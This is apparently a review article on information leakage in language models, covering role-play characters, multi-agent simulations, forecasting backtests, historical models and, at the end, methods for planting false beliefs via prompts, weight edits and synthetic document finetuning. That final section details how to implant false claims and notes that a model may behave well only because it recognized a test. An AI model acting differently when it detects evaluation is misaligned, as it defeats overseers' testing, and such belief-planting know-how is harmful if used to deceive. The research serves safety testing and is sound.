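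Zhang took the second study's prompts about unheard speech and swapped in features from the first study's prompts, one at a time, to find out which mattered. Changing only the layout of the scene record raised Gemma-4-31B's net use from 0 to 62 pp, and from 0 to 96 pp on 96 new scenes. The layout had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B, but a different character sheet raised its net use from 9 to 68 pp. For Falcon-H1-34B, changing only the wording of the companion's question raised net use from 31 to 100 pp.

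Swapping all four features (the system prompt, character sheet, record layout and question) raised average leakage for the 11 open-weight models from 64 to 97 pp. Two proprietary models also leaked more. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 pp, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 0.5 to 13 pp. The other four proprietary models never exceeded 1 pp.

These changes would look harmless to a programmer. A character that passed thorough testing could start telling players everything it was told to ignore after the studio reorganizes the data it sends to the model. A different feature mattered for each model, so there is no known safe layout to recommend, and the studio would have to repeat the test after each change.

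### Rules, reasoning and lists

Stating the boundary more plainly lowers net use but doesn't eliminate it. In the first study, a sentence saying that the character didn't speak the language lowered net use by 32.7 pp, to about 34 pp, but six of the 11 models stayed between 39 and 69 pp. A general rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered net use by about 20 pp, from 82 and 87 pp in ordinary role-play. The rule also lowered permitted use by 9 pp, so some characters stopped reporting things they were allowed to know.

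Longer reasoning rarely helped the open-weight models. In the seven that Zhang tested with reasoning turned on, net use of foreign speech stayed about the same (+0.8 pp), and net use of unheard speech fell by 8.5 pp. Nearly all of that fall came from Qwen3.8-27B, whose net use dropped from 73 to 18 pp while its permitted use rose from 61% to 100%. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse on foreign speech, with net use rising from 63 to 89 pp. In one case, its reasoning included the fact that two people were gossiping in a language the character didn't understand, but its reply still gave the wallet's location.

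Another prompt told the model to list what the character could perceive and understand, then answer from that list. It cut net use by 64.7% on average and reduced permitted use by only 2.0 percentage points. But it works only if the list is correct. Four models wrote lists that left out the hidden information, and they then leaked almost nothing. GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden object or place in 91% of its lists for foreign speech, and six models listed unheard speech as heard in 39% to 93% of cases. Zhang's fallback for developers who can't rely on the access records is to use this prompt and check each list before the model answers from it.

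### Giving the model only the character's view

The remaining methods change what the model reads before it answers. In self-filtering, the model first cuts the scene down to what the character can access. In event removal, software deletes anything the character can't access. In a character view, software replaces each hidden event with what the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away."

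The table compares these methods with the full scene alone and the full scene plus a written rule, on six models and 48 scenes. The first number in each cell is net use of hidden facts, in percentage points, and the second is permitted use, in percent.

| Method | Unheard speech | Unknown language | Hidden action | Private message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scene | 57.2 / 89.7 | 31.0 / 91.5 | 45.7 / 79.3 | 56.8 / 94.2 |
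| Full scene plus rule | 34.4 / 93.4 | 32.3 / 95.6 | 27.2 / 96.6 | 31.3 / 96.8 |
| Self-filtering | 47.7 / 93.5 | 2.0 / 62.9 | 22.2 / 81.5 | 4.8 / 53.0 |
| Event removal | 0.1 / 89.1 | 0.0 / 87.8 | 0.0 / 80.6 | −0.1 / 90.9 |
| Character view | 0.1 / 89.0 | −0.1 / 87.8 | −0.1 / 80.5 | 0.0 / 90.9 |

Unlike the general rule above, the rule in this test raised permitted use, but it left about 30 percentage points of leakage in every column. Self-filtering nearly stopped the leaks of foreign speech and private messages, but it also sharply reduced permitted use. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, reduced a Japanese sentence to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character spoke Japanese, and its permitted use fell from 86% to 0%.

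Event removal and the character view look the same in the table, but they make characters behave differently. Someone who can't see where Alex puts the glove may still notice Alex putting something away. In a test with four models, characters mentioned this observable part of the event in 100% of replies with the character view and 32% when the software had deleted the event. Across all 11 models, the character view lowered average net use from 60.7 pp to zero and raised permitted use by 0.6 pp.

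A net use of zero is almost guaranteed here, because the fact is now absent and the model has no other way to learn it, since the scene is invented. The more informative result is that the characters could still say nearly everything they were entitled to say.

Zhang's scenes are short, follow templates and contain one hidden fact each. Nobody has shown that the same figures hold in a long scene with many characters, each of whom knows part of what the others know. The view also depends on accurate access records. If the software wrongly records that a character was in the room, the model will receive the secret, and repeating it will be correct according to that record.

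### When someone has to work out who knows what

A game engine can reliably record what each character has access to, because it placed the characters and can calculate who is within earshot. For a character taken from a novel, someone has to read the book and decide what the character could know. In *Staying In Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for eight novels by having a language model extract facts from each scene and label which characters could know them, then checking the labels against the text. In one example, Inspector Lestrade shouldn't be able to confirm a deduction Sherlock Holmes made at Baker Street, because Lestrade wasn't there.

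Their system retrieves only the facts that the labels allow, along with summaries of scenes the character attended. They tested it on 4,386 multiple-choice questions, some about things the character could know and others about things it couldn't, for which the right answer was to decline.

| System | Correct answers, character could know (%) | Correctly declined, character couldn't know (%) |
|---|---|---|
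| No retrieval | 36.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 63.8 | 10.0 |
| Full system | 68.1 | 81.2 |
| Labels ignored | 55.0 | 49.8 |
| Labels scrambled | 30.5 | 77.2 |

Ordinary retrieval made characters much worse at declining questions they should not answer, because it searched the whole book. With scrambled access labels, characters still declined most of the questions they should have, but they could answer fewer than a third of the questions about things they did know. A test for leaks alone would therefore have missed most of the damage.

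The 81.2% is probably close to a best case. The labels that controlled retrieval also determined which answers counted as correct, so mistakes in the labels couldn't lower the score.

A filter also can't remove what the model learned in training. With no retrieval, the models declined only 38.2% of the questions they should have declined, probably because they already knew something about the books. Han and colleagues tested this kind of leak more directly. They took cases where GPT-5.5 had recognized a boundary but still answered a factual question correctly, and asked it about the same subject while it played the person concerned. It answered correctly in 510 of 519 cases, so its correct answers were rarely lucky guesses. A character who must not know later history poses the same problem.

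### Conversations written by one model

Researchers who simulate social life have to decide what each simulated person can know. In 2024, many avoided this decision by having one model write both sides of a conversation. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) measured how much difference that makes.

They used Sotopia, a collection of 90 social situations in which two characters have private goals, such as selling a chair for a good price or sharing the driving on a road trip. Each situation ran in three ways:

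- **Script:** one model knew both characters' goals and secrets and wrote the whole conversation.
- **Agents:** two models each played one character and knew only that character's goals and secrets.
- **Mindreaders:** two models took turns, as with agents, but each could also read the other character's goals and secrets.

GPT-4 then scored from 0 to 10 how well the characters had achieved their goals. With GPT-3.5 playing the parts, the averages were 8.44 for scripts, 7.45 for mindreaders and 6.95 for agents. With Mixtral, they were 8.40, 8.30 and 7.49. Shared information accounts for part of the advantage of scripts over agents, and having a single writer accounts for the rest.

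Two examples show why a higher score can mean a worse simulation. In one task, strangers at a party had to find out whether they had a friend in common. On average, the friend's name came up 13% of the way through the scripts and 39% of the way through the conversations between agents. The script's writer had read both lists of friends, so one stranger could ask about the right person almost at once. In a bargaining task, buyer and seller reached a deal in 94% of the scripts and 30% of the conversations between agents, who often walked away.

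Human judges found the scripts more natural, which makes them attractive as training data. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on them and had it play single characters again. Its conversations became as natural as the scripts, and the share of its negotiations that ended in a deal rose to 93%, apparently because it had learned to be agreeable. It barely improved at finding mutual friends. It had learned to mention a name early, but it no longer had access to the other person's list.

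GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are old models, and a model graded how well the characters met their goals, so the exact scores matter less now than the comparison. The practical advice from Zhou and colleagues has lasted better. They asked researchers to report what each simulated person can see, because papers often left this out. They had to read the code of a well-known 2023 simulation of a small town to find this out, and learned that an early version used one model to write whole conversations.

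### What separate knowledge does to a simulation

Studies of how rumors spread, or of how a buyer and seller reach a price, are about differences in what people know. If every simulated person draws on the whole record, the rumor has effectively reached everyone before the simulation starts. The transcripts can still read well. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) criticizes researchers for treating a plausible transcript as evidence of realism. Leaks strengthen this criticism, since Zhou and colleagues' judges preferred the conversations whose writer had too much information.

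Some newer simulations divide the information among the characters from the start. *IMPACT* (2026) simulates a dinner party in a Pompeian household. The host knows the order of events, the guests don't know what comes next, and each household worker is told only about their own duties. A worker who has to fetch the dancer can't act until someone passes on the message.

A different problem appears once the knowledge is properly divided. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave groups of agents 65 decisions that they could get right only by pooling what they knew. In one, four agents had to choose between three refuges. All four knew that one refuge lay across a bridge, but only one knew that the river's water level was just below the bridge, and only one other knew that a dam upstream was about to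 release water.

Across 15 models, a single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, while groups with the facts divided among their members did so 30.1% of the time after discussion. The groups could reason well enough once their members had shared the facts. On 18 of the tasks, making every agent disclose all its facts at the start raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6%. A lighter procedure, in which each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason against the favorite option, raised it to 80.0%.

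That failure is partly realistic for a simulation. On three of the tasks, groups of people with the facts divided among them chose correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% and 73.3% on the same tasks, so dividing the facts reduced its accuracy more than it reduced people's.

*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended Sotopia to workplaces with three to five agents, who could speak to everyone or send private messages. The original Sotopia showed every message to all participants, which did no harm with two but leaked private messages with three or more. The new version builds a separate set of observations for each agent, much like Zhang's character view. The best combination of model and prompt, which used GPT-5, scored 0.62 out of 1 on a measure that combines sharing, asking, speed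 and keeping secrets. Asking was the weakest part, and in 79.8% of asking failures the agent had never asked anyone for the missing information.

Models can keep secrets better without sharing less of what they should. When a separate call to the same model first analyzed what the other agents knew and wanted, Llama 4 Maverick's rate of serious disclosures fell from 24.3% to 6.7%, and its score for appropriate sharing rose from 0.61 to 0.67. Such prompts helped all six models overall, but the format problem that Zhang found may apply to them too.

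Separate prompts can't help when a simulated person is supposed to know less than the model learned in training. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), real fifth graders answered 68.7% of a set of reading questions correctly, while six models told to act like fifth graders scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. A teacher who practiced with these simulated pupils would rarely see a mistake. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls this "competence leakage" and looks for it in 130 conversations between human teachers and simulated children, whose profiles listed what each child had mastered and misunderstood.

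The same fault can distort tests of other AI systems. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) warns that a simulated user who draws on hidden records or the correct solution could be unnaturally cooperative and make an assistant look better than it is. If the kettle shop tested its refund chatbot on simulated customers whose prompts included the full order record, those customers might volunteer the exact purchase date, while a real customer might say only that it was a few weeks ago. The shop then wouldn't learn whether its chatbot asks for the exact date when a customer leaves it out.

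## Models asked to forget the future, and models trained without it

A forecasting test is misleading if the language model has already read about the events it is asked to predict. Suppose an investor wants to know whether a model can predict share prices. Waiting for new prices could take years, so she runs a backtest. She asks the model to forecast past prices as if it were still an earlier date, then compares the forecasts with what happened. If the training data covered those prices, the model may remember them rather than predict them. Researchers call this use of later information "temporal leakage" and the resulting overestimate of the model's skill "lookahead bias."

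The exact question doesn't have to appear in the training data. A model that has read articles from 2024 mentioning the previous year's recession has an unfair advantage when asked whether a recession will start in 2023. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, calculate how little leakage it takes to distort a score. They assume that leaked information pulls an honest forecast part of the way toward the truth:

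P = (1 − w) × P_honest + w × Y

Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and w is the fraction of the leaked information the model uses. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is (P − Y)², where P is the forecast probability, so lower is better. Leakage multiplies the Brier score of an honest forecast by (1 − w)². If an honest forecast gives a 40% chance to something that then happens, its score is 0.36. With w at 0.5, the forecast rises to 70% and the score falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

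Testing only on events after the knowledge cutoff avoids the problem but leaves few questions to test with. As Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, the most capable models tend to have the latest cutoffs, and a fair comparison needs events later than every model's cutoff. Researchers have therefore tried to make models ignorant of a longer stretch of the past, either by instructing them to disregard it or by training them without it.

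### Telling a model that its memory ends

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o to answer as if their knowledge ended at a given date. They used three sets of questions:

- **Facts (675 questions).** With a cutoff in 2022, the US president is Joe Biden.
- **Word meanings (303).** With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" is the sound of a clock.
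- **Consequences (689).** With a cutoff in 2018, the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because nobody yet knows that a pandemic will delay them until 2021.

The instruction worked on about 82.5% of the facts, 70.0% of the meanings and 19.2% of the consequences. The figure for meanings is generous because a definition counted as a success if it was closer to the old sense than the model's usual definition was.

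A question about the president is directly about something that changed after the cutoff, so the model only has to recall who held the office earlier. The Olympics question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to notice that the year it remembers depends on an event it is supposed not to know about, and then work out what people expected before that event. Two models trained to reason at length did much better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o succeeded on 12% to 20%.

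### Restating the limit before answering

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a short step between the instruction and the answer. The Self-Recall prompt has the model write one sentence stating its cutoff. The Question-Recall prompt has it write one sentence about relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years. A combined prompt has it write both, in that order.

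They tested the prompts on 900 wars, battles and other events, 100 from each century from the 13th to the 21st. Without a cutoff instruction, the model had correctly named the year of every event. The researchers then set cutoffs from zero to nine years before each event and asked whether the event had ever occurred. Llama 3.3 70B gave the correct answer, "No", 72.0% of the time with the basic instruction, 81.6% with Self-Recall, 78.2% with Question-Recall and 89.5% with both. Accuracy with the basic instruction rose from 67.3% when the cutoff was zero years before the event to 74.9% when it was nine years before, while accuracy with the combined prompt stayed near 90% at every distance.

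The correct answer was always "No", as in the *CHARM* questions about what characters know. The test therefore doesn't show whether the prompts also made Llama deny events from before the cutoff, which it should still have known about.

The researchers also reran Gao and colleagues' questions about consequences with four answer options. Under the strict score, which required the model to choose the answer that fitted the cutoff, GPT-4o scored 0.505 with the basic instruction and 0.664 with the combined prompt, but only 0.251 when told to think step by step. Asai and colleagues suspect that writing out the reasoning makes the model recall events after the cutoff, which then lead it back to the modern answer. In one sample output that the scoring counts as a success, a model with a cutoff at the end of 2020 described El Salvador's Bitcoin law of June 2021 in detail, then said it had no information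 about later events and answered "No".

The reasoning models that did better were trained in long reasoning, while GPT-4o was only told to reason, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Step-by-step prompting made almost no difference for gpt-oss-120b (0.616 without it, 0.612 with it), so the harm from such prompting depends on the model. The two papers' scores aren't directly comparable, because Asai and colleagues used more answer options and kept only questions that all their models could answer without a cutoff.

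### The wording changes but the forecast doesn't

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024. Tests on newer models measure whether a model told to forget the future forecasts as badly as one that really doesn't know it, which is closer to what the investor needs.

Li and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these, 201 had outcomes from before every model's cutoff and 276 from after. The models did much better on the earlier questions, and telling them that their knowledge ended on January 1, 2023 closed only 48% of the gap. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars receive so much coverage.

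The models' written reasoning rarely showed whether they were using knowledge of later events. An audit found no reference to later events in 98.8% of the reasoning from the models trained to reason, yet their remaining gap was larger than the other models' (0.097 against 0.067 on the Brier scale). In one case, a Gemini model put the historical chance of a similar ceasefire at around 10% to 20%, then gave a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024 a 4% chance. The lower number could come from good judgment or memory, and the reasoning doesn't show which. In a clearer case, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. It recalled the votes in the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments and answered 100%.

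A model can do better on earlier questions than on later ones without any leakage. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions whose outcomes came at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Training legitimately gives a model more information about the world close to its cutoff, and that information goes out of date.

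Li and colleagues answer this in two ways. Human forecasters did about equally well on both sets, so the later questions weren't simply harder. More importantly, the error rose sharply at each model's own cutoff, in September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Stale knowledge should raise the error gradually, so a sudden jump suggests memorized outcomes. Zhang and Stadie recommend the same kind of test. When they applied it and a related one to leading models, they found one clear sign of leakage, and no significant leakage at the cutoffs of five models whose scores had looked suspicious. Leakage therefore needs to be measured in each backtest, because a good score on old questions doesn't show whether it occurred.

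*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the newest test, measures what a model claims to know separately from what it can answer. It uses 2,226 dated US facts, such as monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions. For numerical facts, the model chose among four values spaced about one typical monthly change apart. Each value appeared as two options, one worded as something the model already knew and the other as a prediction. The researchers measured accuracy only on the interest-rate decisions and on questions where repeating the previous month's value would give the wrong answer. Guessing would score about 27% on this set.

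When GPT-5 was told to answer as of the month before the one asked about, the share of its answers claiming prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Given the date December 31, 2020, its answer disclaimed knowledge of Intel's closing share price for January 2021 but gave the correct figure, $55.51, as a prediction. For the period its training covered, it labeled 99% of its answers as predictions, and 82% of those were correct. Its accuracy on later facts was 39%.

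The fictional characters who denied understanding a conversation and then repeated it also stated a limit without obeying it. Gao and colleagues found instructions fairly effective on facts, partly because their questions had an older correct answer that the model could give instead. A request to predict next month's price has no such alternative, so the remembered price remains the most likely answer.

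Asking models what they know doesn't produce a clean test either. GPT-5 still answered correctly on 75% of the facts from its training period that it said it didn't know. Qian and colleagues recommend measuring where a model's knowledge of a subject ends and testing it only on later periods. Developers' stated cutoffs can be poor substitutes for this measurement. Llama 3.3 70B's stated cutoff is December 2023, but its accuracy on these facts fell to chance after mid-2021. Relying on the stated date would exclude ten quarters that could be used for testing.

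Another approach adjusts the model's word probabilities as it writes, without changing the instruction. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, find a prompt that brings out what a model remembers about a company, then weaken the influence of those memories on its answer. Across five models with 7 to 14 billion weights, the largest average correction to a model's investment returns was −67.1% for periods it had trained on. Returns for 2025, which the models had not seen, changed little for the three larger ones. The method avoids retraining, but it needs access to word probabilities that many commercial services don't provide.

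### A model from 1913

The more thorough option is to train a model only on text published before a chosen date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights, and trained it on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. Nearly 98% of the text comes from digitized books in Harvard's library. Because so little old text exists, the training made about two and a half passes over it.

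Scans of old books contain newer text. A page may carry a modern library stamp, a catalog number or a note about a donor, and processing can add web addresses. The team wrote rules to delete this material, along with publishers' addresses and editors' credits. They also built the model's 32,000-token vocabulary from the old text alone.

Wrong dates were harder to catch, because the date in a library's records for a journal or series can be the year it began. The team's filter accepted a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States* that describes the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, because the series dates from 1882. TypewriterLM could give the year Czechoslovakia was founded. An earlier version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the researchers traced this knowledge to a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, first published in 1789.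 Developers who filter out dangerous subjects must also catch stray documents that their filters miss.

Turning the model into an assistant could also have taught it modern facts, words and assumptions, because developers usually fine-tune on conversations written by modern people or other chatbots. The team instead built each reply from a passage published before 1913. A program rejected any reply containing a word that wasn't in the passage or on a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". Any number also had to come from the passage.

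This produced 1,000 examples, and the researchers added 30 dialogues from old books and British parliamentary debates. They then trained the 1913 model to write questions for old replies, which gave a second set of 287,860 examples. The questions still carried modern influence. Claude Opus wrote those for the first 1,000 examples, and human reviewers checked them for later knowledge. A language model chose which examples to keep in the second set.

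### Testing the cutoff

To see whether TypewriterLM respected its cutoff, the team collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia timelines. One test measures how unexpected the model finds the description of an event and its year, in bits per byte:

BPB = NLL / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the sum of −ln(p) over the description's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. Dividing the sum by ln 2 converts it to bits, and dividing by the number of bytes makes descriptions of different lengths comparable. For example, a 100-byte description to which the model gives a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁰ scores 120/100, or 1.2 bits per byte. A higher score means the model gave the text a lower probability for its length.

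TypewriterLM's average score was 1.235 for events before its cutoff and 1.604 for events after it. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, showed no such rise at 1913. This is good evidence that the cutoff had a broad effect, but new words such as "television" would also raise the score, and an average can hide a few leaked facts.

The other test asked each model to explain an event and give its year. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded the answers to the 1,744 questions it could answer itself. An answer earned a strict point if it gave the right year and correct details beyond the description in the question, and a relaxed point if it gave such details, even without the right year. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, strict first and relaxed second, and includes Talkie-1930, a larger historical model with a cutoff at the end of 1930.

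| Model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 examples | 3.6 / 20.5 | 0.0 / 0.3 |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | 6.2 / 20.3 | 0.1 / 0.6 |
| Talkie-1930 | 34.5 / 53.3 | 0.0 / 0.9 |

The low figures in the last column are only limited evidence against leakage, because a model that can explain so few of the events it should know would also fail to reveal much of what had leaked. Talkie's 0.9% is about nine events and TypewriterLM's 0.6% is about seven, so this test can't show which model has less leakage.

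### Talkie and the president of 1936

Talkie-1930 has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens, almost five times as much text as TypewriterLM. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report in *Introducing talkie* that the text includes newspapers, patents and court cases as well as books. They chose 1930 as the cutoff because works published through that year are out of copyright in the United States.

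When asked who was US president in 1936, Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed some of his New Deal laws. The report attributes this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in a caption, but its text describes such knowledge in an earlier, smaller version. The larger model also knows some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered out documents with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. They say leaks may come from modern documents with wrong dates, or from later introductions and footnotes in old books.

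Talkie's conversational training also began with old material, including etiquette manuals, cookbooks and guides to letter writing. The developers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its replies and trained it to produce replies that Claude rated highly, which raised its average rating from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. This probably helps explain why Talkie answers questions better than TypewriterLM, but it also taught Talkie modern habits. The smaller version ended up writing in the numbered lists common on the web.

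### What each method costs

The table compares instructing a current model with training a new one on old text.

| | Instruction | Training on old text |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Later knowledge stays in the weights and can shape every forecast | A small amount, from misdated or annotated documents and modern feedback |
| Capability | That of a current model | Far below current models |
| Cost | A few sentences per question | A cleaned collection of text and a new training run for each cutoff |
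| Style | Fluent but modern | Closer to the period, unless later training changes it |

Part of the capability gap comes from the quality of the training text. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised that to 70%. Newer transcription models make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which the training data is meant to exclude.

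Some of the gap comes from the tests. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, TypewriterLM scored 36.1% and the smaller, modern Qwen3-4B scored 65.9%. When Luo and colleagues rewrote suitable questions in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose to 40.0% and Qwen's fell to 54.0%. Levine and colleagues compared Talkie with a twin trained on web text and found that removing anachronistic questions roughly halved Talkie's disadvantage.

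*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models represent English-language settings from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the test compared the probabilities that models gave to different answers. When models had to write their own answers, commercial ones did better, although none was fully convincing.

Each cutoff also needs its own model. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, with only 1.3 billion weights each. Qian and colleagues tested the 2014 version and ten similar models on their set of financial facts. All scored near chance on facts from both before and after their cutoffs, so they were too weak to show whether a strict cutoff had worked. Historical text can be even scarcer in languages other than English. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained Polish models on 3.1 billion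 words from before 1918.

For an investor testing a current model, neither method is a good substitute for using events after the model's knowledge cutoff. Telling the model to forget the future doesn't remove the prices it remembers, and a model trained on old text is a different model and a much weaker forecaster. Historical models are more useful for studying the past. For example, when asked what a coach is, TypewriterLM described a covered vehicle drawn by two horses.

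### When an old model seems to foresee something

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be strong evidence that models can produce new ideas, but only if nothing about the theory had leaked into the training data.

TypewriterLM's answer about the International Labour Organization shows how hard it is to establish that no later information leaked into a model's training data. The model said that a conference in Washington established the organization in 1919, six years after the model's cutoff. The question had already named the organization and said it was founded, so the model added only the place and the year. Those details are too specific to be a likely guess. The researchers haven't found a document that contains them, but that doesn't rule out a leak.

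Even without a leak, a correct prediction may not show much insight. Many writers before 1914 expected a war in Europe, and a model could predict one by repeating them. Someone who asks hundreds of questions will also get some lucky answers, and is likely to remember those. It would be more convincing if a model did well on many questions, including some about plausible events that never happened, and a second model with an earlier cutoff and separately checked training text did similarly well.

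Tasks that supply new material are easier to interpret. Given examples of Python, a programming language that appeared decades after 1930, Talkie wrote a function to decode a simple cipher by changing a plus sign in the encoding function to a minus. A leaked document is a less likely explanation for this result, because the model could work from the examples in its context. The achievement is modest, because all the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples.

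The more impressive a historical model's prediction is, the more reason there is to suspect leakage. In Zhang and Stadie's model, leakage helps most with well-covered events that surprised people at the time, and predicting those events would also make a historical model look most prescient.

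## Planting facts by prompt, weight edit and synthetic documents

Builders of historical models try to keep knowledge out of them, while other researchers try to make a model treat a false claim as true, mostly for safety research. A model may behave well only because it has recognized a test, so testers want to make it treat the test as real. They also want to see how models act under conditions that don't exist yet.

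A single passage in the prompt can often get a model to repeat a false claim, but these uses also require the model to act on the claim when nobody mentions it and keep to it when someone objects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) use the term "belief depth" for how closely a planted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. They planted 24 claims in three ways: with a convincing system prompt, by editing the weights directly, and by synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains the model further on many generated documents that treat the claim as true. One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (177°C).

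### How the three methods work

For each claim, the team began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. The cake description also includes frozen butter, a quarter cup of vanilla extract and boiling water in the batter. Such details answer questions that the claim alone leaves open. For instance, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance, a year on Earth might have a different length, and the description can specify whether it does.

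Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 20 system prompts that were meant to be as convincing as possible, and the team kept the most effective one. Pasting the description itself into the system prompt was less effective.

For the weight edits, the team used AlphaEdit, a method by Fang and colleagues (2025). A model's feed-forward modules multiply activations, the numbers passing through the network, by matrices of weights. AlphaEdit looks for the layer that holds the old fact. There it records the activations k for the subject, such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking", and the output v that leads to the new answer, "450°F". It then calculates a change Δ to that layer's matrix W so that, as nearly as possible,

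(W + Δ)k = v and ΔK₀ = 0

K₀ contains activations from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Because ΔK₀ is zero, (W + Δ)K₀ equals WK₀, so the edited matrix produces the same outputs for those activations as before. In principle, the edit changes the baking temperature the model gives and little else.

SDF changes the weights by ordinary training instead:

1. A language model lists kinds of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and then thinks up specific documents of each kind.
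2. It writes the documents, which average about 500 tokens, and criticizes and revises each one.
3. The researchers put a short marker at the start of every document and mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They train the model to predict the text of the mixture, but not the marker.

The synthetic half comes to about 20 million tokens per claim. Generating it cost roughly $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. Models typically started to adopt a claim at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

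The variety of the training documents matters more than their credibility. A model trained on paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about the claim as well as a model trained on varied documents, but applied the claim much less in other settings. Replacing the invented experts in the documents with famous ones made no difference. Even a notice at the top of every document, stating that the text was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, made the training less effective only for the least plausible claims.

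The team sorted the claims by how strongly they conflict with what a model already knows.

| Class | Claims | Example | What the model has learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | A rising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024 | Nothing about the event |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in August 2022 | Reports of the real result |
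| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge that contradicts the claim on inspection |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science or history |

The cake claim is in the egregious class, so it is a hard case for every method.

### Acting on the claim unprompted

The prompts in the generality tests never mention the claim. For the cake claim, the team asked the model to do a related job, such as writing code for a smart oven or building a web page with a baking recipe. They also asked about a consequence of the claim, the safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment. They then asked for a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run because heat affects how long they last.

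Most tests used Llama 3.3 70B with one claim planted at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the true one, and the scores exclude answers that did not clearly fit either.

Prompts and SDF both passed, with models applying most planted claims in all three kinds of test, although they used egregious ones less often in practical tasks. SDF's success is more notable because a request to write oven code looks nothing like the articles and textbooks used in training. The claims also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, though all the documents were in English.

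AlphaEdit, the weight-editing method, mostly failed to plant facts. One false claim was that traders unconsciously set prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, a pattern supposedly discovered in 2018 by an invented researcher. When asked to repair a trading program, both the prompted model and the SDF model used the invented theory and cited its discoverer. The edited model used Fibonacci price levels, which real traders also watch, but did not use the invented theory.

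Much of this is because AlphaEdit links a short subject to a short answer, so the team had to break each description into single sentences. "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" is short enough, but it doesn't identify the amendment. A sentence that identifies it is longer, and the activations at the end of the subject then carry information about everything before it, which makes the edit less precise. Adding edits for more rewordings of each sentence did not consistently improve the results.

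Results for events after the training cutoff are the weakest evidence that any of the methods works. The team mostly chose surprising real events, so the model treated the false version, in which nothing happened, as likely even before it was planted.

### Telling the model that it may be wrong

To test robustness, the team told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In other tests, they asked it to find the error in a text that stated the claim, or had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the claim over four turns.

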